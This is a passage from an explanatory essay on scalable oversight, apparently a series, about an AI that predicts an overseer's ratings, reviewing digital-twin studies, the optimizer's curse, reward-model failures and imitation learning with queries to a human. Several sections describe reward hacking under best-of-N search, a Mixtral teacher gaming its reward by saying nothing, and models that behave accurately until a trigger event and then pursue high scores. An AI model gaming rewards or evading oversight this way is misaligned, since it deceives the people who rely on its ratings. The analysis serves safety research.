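The average predictor is more accurate because it is off by 1 point for three people and 3 points for Hugh, and has no error on the second question. But it doesn't capture how Hugh differs from the others, so if Arthur relied on it, he would change Hugh's password when Hugh wanted a phone call. The predictor that scores 80% would lead Arthur to do what each of the four people prefers.

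*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies comparing 1,784 people with their digital twins, which are GPT-4.1 simulations that could draw on each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers varied how much information they gave the model about each person.

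| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about someone's personality, abilities and finances added almost nothing to accuracy. They did help to rank people, but the correlation was low, at 0.197. This is partly because the records have limited predictive value. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on the same records and up to 650 other people's answers to the question being predicted, and its correlation stayed below 0.29.

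Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what the twins were missing. They split person $p$'s answer to question $i$ into four parts:

$$x_{pi} = m_i + g_p + h_{pi} + e_{pi}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the average answer to the question, $g_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, $h_{pi}$ is the part of the answer specific to this person on this question, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Hugh's unusually strong wish for Arthur to ask him first would be in $h_{pi}$, as would most of what distinguishes his aims from other people's.

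Ahn and colleagues estimated the sources of variation in people's answers using Twin-2K-500, the public dataset Peng and colleagues used for their twins, in which 2,058 people answered some questions twice. After subtracting the average answers, they found that 6.4% of the remaining variation came from people's general tendencies, 54.8% was specific to the combination of person and question, and 38.8% was noise. The twins recovered about a tenth of the variation specific to person and question. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, so most of what the twins missed was stable and, in principle, predictable.

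The same twins scored well on the usual accuracy measure, reaching 89.0% of the people's own consistency, but predicting the average of other people's answers reached 92.6%. This baseline beat the twins in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined.

On Peng and colleagues' studies, fine-tuning made the twins' answers vary more like real people's, but the twins captured less of what was distinctive about each person. The spread of their answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the person-specific part they recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variation to 1.7.

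Other studies have found the same gap between groups and individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* and found that twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and fuller records did not reliably fix this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models predicting personality scores often had low average errors even though they predicted nearly the same scores for everyone.

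The revised study by Park and colleagues is the best evidence to the contrary. Its fully informed twins agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a twin that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Twins that had only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with the uninformed twin 75% of the time, so the extra information made the twins' answers closer to the person's than to generic ones.

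A stronger model and easier questions probably each explain some of this. The twins could see a person's answers to closely related survey questions. The interviews also stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their data. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points that were specific to the person, compared with 0.4 of 49.7 on 29 other questions.

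Arthur's predictor may predict Hugh's responses accurately on subjects where his past ratings are relevant, but elsewhere predict how people in general would respond. Its overall accuracy score would not show which subjects are which.

### What the errors would do to an overseer's aims

Peng and colleagues sort the failures of their twins into five distortions. The twins differ too little from one another, lean on demographic stereotypes, represent some groups better than others, share certain opinions that people don't, and reason too well. Park and colleagues measured several of these again on their own participants:

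| | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Tilt towards the choice that earns most, in five games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Too little variety is probably the mildest of these errors for an overseer's aims. If most people care somewhat about being asked first and Hugh cares a great deal, a twin of Hugh would tend to care too little. Anyone who knows what most people think can predict the direction of this error, so builders could look for it. Simulations can also misrepresent the differences between groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reported for the Pew Research Center that artificial respondents exaggerated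 differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

The twins' excess consistency is harder to interpret. Their opinions fit together better than real people's do, and also fit a political ideology better. A simulated Hugh with this fault might apply his dislike of losing control everywhere, while the real Hugh makes exceptions for his accountant and his sister. Some of those exceptions may be muddles that he would drop after three hours of thought, but others may reflect things he cares about, and a twin that removes those too has changed his aims.

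Simulations can also be more rational than the people they simulate. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models the Twin-2K-500 records and checked whether the twins reproduced 16 effects from research on biased judgement. The models reproduced between 5 and 11. In one task, people repeatedly guess an uncertain outcome, and the best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome every time. All six models chose this strategy, but only 30% of the real participants did.

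Another task involved a vaccine that carries its own risk. About 45% of people typically refuse such a vaccine even when the disease is more dangerous, because causing harm by acting seems worse to them than letting it happen. Refusal rates for the five models that Zhang and Ma report ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

Hugh would presumably get the betting task right himself after a few hours, so that twin may be closer to Arthur's target than Hugh's quick answer is. The vaccine case is less clear, because some people who refuse it are making a mistake, while others have a moral view about causing harm that they would keep however long they thought about it. This is Mindermann and Armstrong's problem of separating what a person wants from their errors. A twin that reasons too well in effect settles the problem by treating the refusal as an error.

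The money games have the same ambiguity. In Park and colleagues' study, giving the twins fuller information roughly halved the other distortions but left their tilt towards maximising earnings unchanged. Even the best-informed twins predicted the players' choices no better than guessing the average choice for every player. People who give money away in such games probably want to, at least some of the time.

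Peng and colleagues also found that twins could show a bias for the wrong reason. People tend to stay with an option that was preselected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment on the bias but not in a new version of it, probably because the model's training data included the famous one. A simulated Hugh could likewise display a well-known human weakness without any process resembling the one that causes it in people.

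The pull towards a generic person matters most on questions where that generic person has a definite opinion. Peng and colleagues' twins were on average 0.252 of the scale away from the real people, 0.175 from a twin given no information about them, and 0.132 from twins given only demographic facts. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the real people were, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. If a predictor leaned this way about Hugh, it might overrate what Arthur does without human involvement. Such an error would favour the same sort of action every time, unlike a general loss of variety.

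This lean may not be permanent. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan slant in their best twins, although they did not test attitudes to technology in the same way. The accuracy of a simulation of Hugh would also depend on who he is, since Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

### Judging a new acquaintance

Most of these studies concern opinions that a person already holds, while an overseer has to judge something new. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that kind of judgment. It used recorded video calls of at least 25 minutes between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. The researchers held back a call from each of 710 people and built an AI twin of each person from their other calls, basic facts and personality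 ratings. Each twin then rated the partner its original had met in the held-back call.

The twins' ratings correlated with those of the people they simulated at 0.23 to 0.24. When the researchers used the twins to work out which of two people had liked the other more, they were right for 53% to 54% of pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Using a person's ratings of earlier partners was slightly more accurate, at 56%. The twins also gave lower ratings, averaging between 4.3 and 4.5, compared with 6.0 for the people.

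Giving a twin the average past rating of the person it simulated corrected most of the harshness and raised the correlation to 0.284. When the researchers supplied somebody else's average instead, the correlation dropped to 0.005. The twin was mostly repeating the number it was given and had little ability to correct a wrong one.

Ye and colleagues also tried to make the twins talk more like their originals, by training on people's speech and by adjusting the model's internal activity for each person. They had two twins hold a simulated first conversation and checked how well it predicted how much the real pair liked each other. In an exploratory second round that used both changes, the correlation fell from 0.277 to 0.094, and a twin repeated a whole sentence in 69% of conversations. Making a twin of Hugh sound more like him may therefore make its judgments less like his, though this test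 used only one open model with 27 billion parameters, and larger ones might cope better.

People who don't know Hugh might never notice the errors in a simulation of Hugh. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) reports a study in which five strangers and seven acquaintances of the person being simulated chose between real and generated responses. The strangers picked the best simulations at least as often as the real responses, but the acquaintances picked the real ones most often. The groups are tiny, but the result fits Yudkowsky's objection that fooling a judge shows only that this judge couldn't tell the difference.

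Twins may be more useful when builders combine them with the person's real judgements. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built twins of 500 users of a film-rating site. The twins' ratings of a new film correlated with the users' at 0.349. The researchers then used the twins only to learn how ratings of the new film relate to ratings of 249 others, and predicted each user's rating by applying that relation to the user's real ratings of those films. The correlation rose to 0.516. Putting the same real ratings in the model's prompt instead raised it only to 0.406.

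These twins captured much of how tastes go together, even when they matched tastes to the wrong people. Arthur's builders could use a simulated Hugh in the same way, anchored to his real ratings. But the method depends on the relations between judgements being right, and the twins exaggerate those relations when they make people too consistent.

### Quick answers and slow thought

Park and colleagues' participants took a median of 55 minutes to answer more than 220 survey questions, or less than 15 seconds a question. None of these studies measured how well a twin predicts a verdict that took the person hours of thought, or how often the person would reach the same verdict again. The retest ceiling for considered judgement is therefore also unknown. It could be higher than 79.5% if thought removes careless answers, or lower if long thought can lead the same person to different verdicts.

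Long deliberation would add other difficulties. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that most research assumes a simulation stays equally faithful throughout a long conversation. Twins also do worse on new situations than on a person's current beliefs, according to *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report from 虎嗅网.

There is also less evidence about how twins reach their answers than about the answers themselves. Zhang and Ma compared the words that people and three smaller language models associate with a given word, and fewer than half of the words in the resulting networks appeared in both the people's and the models'. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025), artificial respondents who had stated opposing preferences and said they were hard to persuade could still agree in conversation. There is little reason to treat a stated preference as an aim if the respondent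 doesn't act on it.

Park and colleagues give an example of a twin reaching the right answer by different reasoning from the participant's. One survey question is whether the participant has a supervisor at work. The participant didn't say in the interview but mentioned being enrolled in school, so the model infers that a full-time student is unlikely to have a job and answers no. The participant also answers no, but from direct knowledge. If the student worked at weekends, the two answers would differ.

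## Questions unlike any the overseer has judged

If a twin infers that a student has no job, it will be right about most students but wrong about one who works at weekends. Arthur's predictor runs the same risk on a larger scale, because it must rate many actions that neither Hugh nor anyone in its training data has judged.

A predicted rating of such an action can be wrong because Hugh himself would judge it badly, in which case an accurate simulation repeats his mistake. It can also be wrong because Hugh would judge it well and the simulation gives a different answer. If $V(a)$ is the rating Hugh would give if he made no mistakes by his own standards, the total error is

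$$\hat{R}(a) - V(a) = \bigl[\hat{R}(a) - R(a)\bigr] + \bigl[R(a) - V(a)\bigr].$$

Suppose someone phones the charity using a perfect copy of Hugh's sister's voice and asks for an emergency loan. Hugh doesn't know that software can copy voices, so he would approve the loan, and a faithful simulation of him would too.

Then a supporter leaves the charity a house with an elderly tenant in it. Hugh would refuse to evict her, because his grandmother once lost her home that way. None of his past ratings involved tenants, and the simulation favours evicting her and selling the house.

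Finally, a company offers to buy the letters families have written to the charity so that it can train an AI on them. Hugh doesn't realise that the AI could repeat the families' secrets, so he is mildly in favour. The simulation is strongly in favour, because it shares the digital twins' tolerance for automation.

| Action | Predicted rating | Hugh's considered rating | Rating without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
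| Lend the money | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Evict the tenant and sell | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sell the letters | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The predictor overrates selling the letters by 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the simulation and 0.5 from Hugh. Asking the real Hugh would save the tenant, but he would still lend the money and probably still sell the letters.

### Human judgement outside its usual range

Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. The Issawiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a person to a badly designed AI that nobody understands, and which is safe only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

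Dai gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to switch the game off, and does it matter whether the player saves it first or whether an identical copy is running elsewhere? Leaving it on might waste resources that could do more good, so that isn't automatically the safe answer either. Most people's moral feelings developed without any cases like this.

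The wiki page also quotes the more pessimistic idea that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others about as powerful as themselves. If so, a faithful copy of an ordinary friendly person might become less friendly as it gained power. We could learn little about this from Hugh's record at a small charity.

On the other hand, people already live in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, and they have often coped well by reasoning explicitly. Strong feelings can also alert people to bad reasoning, as when a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people should be killed. Dai thinks feelings and reasoning can check each other, although both can be wrong in the same direction.

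Christiano's imagined Hugh has hours to think and assistants to consult, so he should make fewer of these mistakes than the real Hugh does in a hurry. But extra time wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake about the loan, since he might spend three hours worrying about his sister without doubting that she had called. Thinking for that long could also change his values.

### Invented memories and signs of being simulated

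A simulated Hugh could also find evidence that he is a simulation. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai asked Cohen whether the imitated people would think they were real, and what they would say about their childhoods. Cohen replied that a good enough imitation would have false childhood memories. If its training tasks included no conversation, it might fail to answer as a person would.

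Dai then supposed that the training data contained nothing about childhood. The imitation would presumably make up something plausible, but it might not remember later what it had said. If it realised its memories were made up, it might panic, either because a person would or because nothing in the data covered the situation. Cohen answered that if remembering was necessary to predict people's outputs, models that didn't remember would become less probable. This answer works only if the data include conversations that test the memories, and Dai was asking about data without such conversations.

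Dai also found that Cohen's design could produce contradictions. The imitator draws its actions from many possible models of the household. If the weather is good in one model and bad in another, someone who asks about it twice could get two different answers. Cohen proposed drawing one model and keeping it until a real person next acts. He admitted that answers given before and after that person acts could still conflict.

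Most of Hugh's memories don't affect his ratings, but his grandmother's eviction does. A predictor with no information about it might invent a grandmother who made her money in property, and the simulated Hugh would then evict the tenant without guilt.

Cohen expected an imitation to take itself for a real person unless it saw something that would make a real person suspect they were running on a computer. Dai pointed out that an imitation whose job was to manage other imitations would have good reason to suspect that it was one itself, and that this situation would be far from anything in the training data.

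Hugh could reach the same suspicion without seeing anything odd. He knows Arthur mostly imagines his ratings. If Arthur consults the real Hugh once for every million imagined ratings, then by simple counting, a Hugh who is rating an action has about a one-in-a-million chance of being real. He might carry on as usual, since his rating affects real donors either way. Or he might lose interest in a charity he will never see again, or start to worry about what happens to him when the rating ends.

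Training a predictor only for accuracy pushes it to keep such thoughts out of the rating, because it must match the opinion of the real Hugh, whose life continues after he gives the rating. But long deliberations provide few real ratings to train on, so this pressure is weakest when the simulated Hugh has the most time to think about his situation.

Cohen suggested testing all these worries by imagining that the real humans were called in at that point to choose the action, and asking whether they would wonder if they were real or would try to take over the world.

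The test helps show whether a failure comes from Hugh's own judgment or from an inaccurate simulation of him. The real Hugh, asked to manage a team of imitations, would look round his own kitchen and get on with the job. If the simulated Hugh panicked instead, the simulation would be at fault, and more data about Hugh could correct it. If the real Hugh would also do something dangerous, a more accurate simulation would not help.

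However, the test covers dangerous actions rather than bad judgements, so lending money to the impostor would pass. It also describes someone who has just walked in, and Cohen and Dai agreed that the real people would not remember what the imitation had been doing. Those people might have time to review only its last hundred or so actions, which Dai compared to having amnesia and writing a program with the help of notes.

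### Why the top rating is often an error

Arthur's own search also leads him to actions that his predictor rates inaccurately. He takes the action with the highest predicted rating, and an action is more likely to come first if the predictor rates it too high. This is true even if the predictor's errors average to zero across all actions.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example, in which three alternatives are all worth zero and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that alternative can expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

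For Arthur, suppose that $N$ actions are equally good and that their predicted ratings have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$. The winner's average overrating is

$$\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_N)\bigr],$$

where each $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable. This grows slowly with $N$ but doesn't stop growing.

When the actions are equally good, Arthur loses nothing whichever one he picks. He can lose when one action is better than the rest. Suppose that each of the $N$ actions deserves a rating of 0.3, and add one action that deserves 0.6 and whose predicted rating has the same kind of error.

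| Equally good actions | Average overrating of the winner | Chance that Arthur picks the better action once it is added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 3.5% |

This example is harsh, because a larger search usually finds more good actions too. If the true ratings are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-looking of 1,000 actions appears about 0.46 better than average but is really about 0.23 better. Arthur still gains by searching, but only half as much as he expected. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their original figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

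As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what is typical, and moves unreliable estimates further. If actions have an average true rating of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the prediction for action $a$ has an error of size $\sigma_a$, the adjusted rating is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}\bigl(\hat{R}(a) - m\bigr).$$

If $m = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a familiar action with a predicted rating of 0.75 and an error of 0.05 has an adjusted rating of 0.70. A strange action with a predicted rating of 0.9 and an error of 0.3 has an adjusted rating of 0.54, so Arthur should take the familiar one. Without the adjustment he would choose the strange action, and a wide search would find many more like it. But the adjustment works only if he knows how unreliable his predictor is for each action, which is hardest to know for the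 strangest ones.

The effect of a reward model's errors depends on how often very large ones occur, as well as on their typical size. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when a system generates $N$ responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, assuming that the true quality of a response has an upper and a lower limit. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen response keeps getting better as $N$ grows. If very large errors are slightly more common, the improvement levels off. If enormous errors are common enough, the chosen response eventually becomes no better than one picked at random.

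It can also be worse than random, even with normal errors, if the errors are largest for the worst responses. In one simulation where this happened, the scores still ranked pairs of responses correctly up to 83% of the time. Arthur could easily be in this position, because an action that no sensible person has ever taken may be both worse than usual and harder to rate.

### Reward models and judges on unfamiliar inputs

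Gui and colleagues also tested 13 trained reward models on five public sets of tasks, with 32 responses to each request. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top-scoring eighth of responses were no worse than average.

The other six combinations involved writing computer programs. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, picking the top-scoring program of 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than picking one at random. Limiting the number of candidates recovered about 9 points on average across the six.

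A test with 32 candidates is weak evidence of how well a search through a million will work. If the scores are misleading only for the top millionth of candidates, the fault has almost no effect until the search approaches a million. Arthur's builders could therefore see his choices improve at every scale they tested, then get worse at the larger scale they used.

In a separate test on mathematics problems, the researchers changed the input to the reward models. When a reward model based on Tulu 3 was given answers without their questions, the best number of candidates to choose from fell from 64 to 4, and choosing from 256 was 6 percentage points worse than choosing from 4. With the same answers, results with a Skywork reward model kept improving up to 256 candidates. The Tulu 3 model's top scores may have become misleading mainly because the layout changed, since hiding the question while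 keeping the usual conversation format caused no clear decline.

Reward models trained on the same data can still score unfamiliar inputs differently. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concludes that good performance on familiar inputs is little guarantee of good performance on unfamiliar ones.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines a similar problem in robots that generate several possible actions and take the one with the highest predicted score. The more candidates the robots generated, the more often they chose actions whose scores were too high. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions helped somewhat, but no single amount of spreading worked best in every case.

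Model judges also have trouble with specialised material. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. An examining committee gave the models' written judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100. Another language model graded the same work, and its grades differed substantially from the committee's.

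*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews similar failures in medicine. LLM judges sometimes invented flaws in a response or changed the task they were supposed to grade. On some features of clinical summaries, they agreed with experts less than an older automatic measure of text similarity did. The review concludes that judges imitate what scoring looks like instead of reliably applying their criteria as rules. A simulated Hugh with this fault would produce text that reads like Hugh's deliberation about the tenant but doesn't give her the weight he would.

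New events cause problems for an ideal predictor too. In work on training a system to stay close to a trusted predictor, Cohen and colleagues considered models of a human that are accurate until some event first happens and then start to pursue high scores. Until the event, such a model fits the data exactly as well as one that stays accurate, so more data doesn't lower its relative probability. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the model keeps about a millionth of the accurate model's probability.

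A trained system can provably use this leftover probability to score nearly the maximum after the event while staying close to the predictor. More data helps only by using up the simplest new events, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

They also ran a small experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a teacher. It earned points when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a limit on how far it could depart from the original model. Under the looser of two limits, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply earned half the available points. Another language model rated the original teacher better in about 89% of comparisons. The experiment didn't test the theorem directly, but it showed that such a limit may not prevent behaviour that is unusual but simple.

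### Asking the real Hugh

Arthur could avoid many of these errors by asking Hugh when a question is unfamiliar. Under Cohen's rule from *Just Imitate Humans?*, Arthur would ask whenever he expected to learn more than $g$ from the answer. When he doesn't ask, his predictions diverge from the true model's by at most $g/w$, where $w$ is the probability he assigns to the true model.

The limit follows from the definition of information gain. Suppose model $i$ has probability $w_i$ and predicts Hugh's answer with the distribution $p_i$. The imitator's overall prediction is the weighted average $q = \sum_i w_i p_i$, and the information it expects from asking is

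$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, q).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the true model's term, $w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, can't exceed the total. If the total is below $g$, dividing by $w$ gives the limit.

Suppose Arthur has two equally probable models of Hugh. Both give a 90% chance that he would approve of a routine password reset, so Arthur has nothing to learn and doesn't ask. One model gives a 90% chance that Hugh would approve of evicting the tenant, and the other gives 10%. The expected information gain is about 0.37 nats, far above a threshold of 0.0001, so Arthur asks. He wouldn't ask about a choice that both models predict Hugh would make by tossing a coin, because the answer wouldn't help to tell the models apart.

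Unlike Christiano's proposal that Hugh should approve of Arthur consulting him, this rule can work even if the simulated Hugh doesn't care about being asked, because it depends on disagreement between models. But it fails when all the models that Arthur takes seriously make the same mistake. If they all share the digital twins' tolerance for automation, they will agree about selling the letters and Arthur won't ask. The limit still holds in that case, but $w$ is so small that the limit guarantees almost nothing.

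*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a more cautious imitator. At each step, it selects the most probable models of the human. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the human what to do. If one model gives eviction 0.7 and keeping the tenant 0.3, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator evicts her with probability 0.2, keeps her with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.5.

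If the true model is among those selected, the imitator acting alone never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. So if Hugh would never evict a tenant, his imitation would never evict one on its own. The setting $\alpha$ controls how many models the imitator selects, and the true model stays in the selection forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. With $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, that probability is at least 99%.

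The imitator also needs less and less help. If $\theta_t$ is the probability that it asks at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, the paper proves that

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Bigr] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Bigr).$$

Since the sum is finite, the imitator can't keep asking with a probability of 10% forever. Another theorem, which covers whole courses of events, limits the probability of something happening with the imitator acting if it would be extremely unlikely with the human acting throughout. Unlike most earlier guarantees for imitators, this one doesn't require the world to restart after a mistake.

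The limits are very loose, though. With two actions and the values of $w$ and $\alpha$ above, the sum of cubes could be as large as $5 \times 10^{19}$. The imitator in the paper's toy example did far better. It had about half a million candidate models and chose restaurants for a travel agent's three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, about three eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

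All these results assume that the true model of the human is among the imitator's candidate models. The researchers call this unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real person. They think the imitator might still be safe if its best approximation of the human rarely causes the bad event, but they don't prove it. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) cites a 2025 method that successfully imitates a single expert without this assumption. That method learns from existing data and doesn't query the expert.

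Arthur would need a different version, because he ranks actions instead of imitating them. He could give each action the lowest rating that any plausible model of Hugh gives it:

$$L(a) = \min_i \hat{R}_i(a).$$

If one of the models is accurate, $L(a)$ is never above Hugh's real rating, so Hugh will rate the chosen action at least as highly as $L(a)$ predicts. But one mistaken model can rule out a good action, and Arthur may have to ask Hugh about many actions that turn out to be fine. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries another kind of pessimism with a single reward model, using techniques developed to make systems explore.

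### How well systems know when to ask

In practice, a system has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall.

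The agent could hand over to a mentor when it seemed uncertain. Several sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations, including one that used a group of models (an ensemble), worked no better than asking at random. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. A simple check on how strongly the agent favoured its chosen move did better, as did a small fixed chance of asking at every step. But the fixed chance worked partly because running to the wall did no harm, so it didn't matter if the agent asked late.

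Some guarantees for this kind of asking also cover cases where one mistake can be catastrophic, although they too assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent can learn. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), each step has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Small risks add up, since a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 100 steps gives only a 37% chance of avoiding it altogether. The aim is an agent that eventually avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

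Plaut and colleagues later proved a similar result for rewards in settings where some mistakes are permanent. Their result also assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity exactly. But the tenant's house might look very similar to an empty one by any measure Arthur had learned from property sales.

Language models respond fairly well to being told when to quit. Plaut reports a test of 12 models on 144 tasks that used software tools. Precise instructions on when to quit raised the models' average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. These instructions were not compared with a general instruction to be careful, so the option of quitting may not explain the whole gain.

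Even rare questions could take up a lot of Hugh's time. If Arthur made a billion decisions and asked about one in a million, Hugh would have 1,000 questions to answer. At three hours each, they would take him about a year and a half of full-time work. If a question came up while Hugh was asleep, Arthur would also need something harmless to do until Hugh woke up.

When the problem is a missing fact, looking it up may help more than asking for a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a model judge that searches the web when it is unsure of a factual answer, and passes the case to a human if it is still unsure. Its developers set the thresholds for searching and for passing on a case using cases with known answers, to limit how often it accepts a wrong verdict. Before asking Hugh about the loan, Arthur could search for ways that people impersonate relatives and show Hugh the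 results. Hugh could then ring his sister back on her own number.

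## Errors that build up over a long simulated deliberation

A simulated Hugh can also start from a familiar question and arrive at unfamiliar thoughts. Each thought depends on earlier ones, which the simulation itself produced. At one thought a second, three hours of deliberation takes 10,800 steps.

Suppose the simulated Hugh is deciding whether to sell the house with the elderly tenant in it. Five minutes in, he thinks that a charity which keeps a house it could sell is taking food from the hungry. The real Hugh would never put it so strongly. The simulation must now predict Hugh's next thought, but its evidence covers only what Hugh thinks after thoughts of his own. It may treat the harsh thought as a sign that Hugh is a harsh man, and make the next one harsher. After three hours, the simulated Hugh may approve an eviction that he would have rejected in the first minute.

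Accumulated error is the gap between the simulated deliberation and the real one. The real Hugh might also change his mind over three hours, and a simulation that reproduced that change would not be in error.

### How mistakes multiply

Errors can build up in the same way when a car learns to drive from recordings of good drivers. The recordings show how to stay in the middle of the lane but rarely how to get back from the edge, so a small swerve can lead to a bigger one.

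Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the classic analysis, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose an imitator has a probability $\varepsilon$ of departing from the expert at each step, as long as it is still in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case it never recovers, and every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1. A first mistake at step $t$ of $H$ then costs $H-t+1$, so the expected total is at most

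$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this comes to about 5 for 100 steps and 20 for 200, so doubling the length quadruples the total. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and Bagnell showed that the faster growth can happen even in a world with only three situations.

Corrections can slow this growth. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the imitator acts and the expert says what to do in every situation it reaches, including those it reached by mistake. The imitator trains on these answers and learns to recover from its mistakes. If an expert who took over after any wrong step could limit the damage from that step to $\mu$, the total damage is roughly $\varepsilon H \mu$, which grows only in proportion to the length $H$. With $\mu = 5$, it is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200. But some mistakes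 may ruin everything that follows, in which case $\mu$ is as large as $H$ and the total damage again grows with the square of the length.

Hugh would read simulated deliberations and write down what he would have thought next. After the thought about taking food from the hungry, he might write that this is unfair to the tenant. The simulation would then learn that Hugh pulls back from such thoughts.

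Foster and colleagues found that corrections are less necessary than the older analysis suggests. Language models usually learn by giving high probability to everything in their training examples. Suppose an imitator learns this way and applies one set of learned rules at every step, while the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. They proved that the chance of the imitator departing from the expert anywhere in a run then has an upper limit that depends on the number of demonstrations but not on the length of the run. If that chance is 1%, the expected number of steps that go wrong is at most 1% of the total, so it grows at most in proportion to the length of the run.

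The proof relies on the imitator and the expert being in identical situations until they first disagree. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators fell no further behind the expert when the task was longer.

Hugh does not fit these conditions well. People make different choices on different days, and Foster and colleagues proved that when an expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Their main results also assume that some version of the imitator matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi and Block (2025) dropped this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and proved that training on next-word prediction can do worse than the best available imitator by a factor that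 grows at least in proportion to the length. Other methods could avoid this if computation were unlimited.

The demonstrations also have to be as long as the run, so Hugh would need to write out three-hour deliberations thought by thought.

### Whether a mind corrects itself

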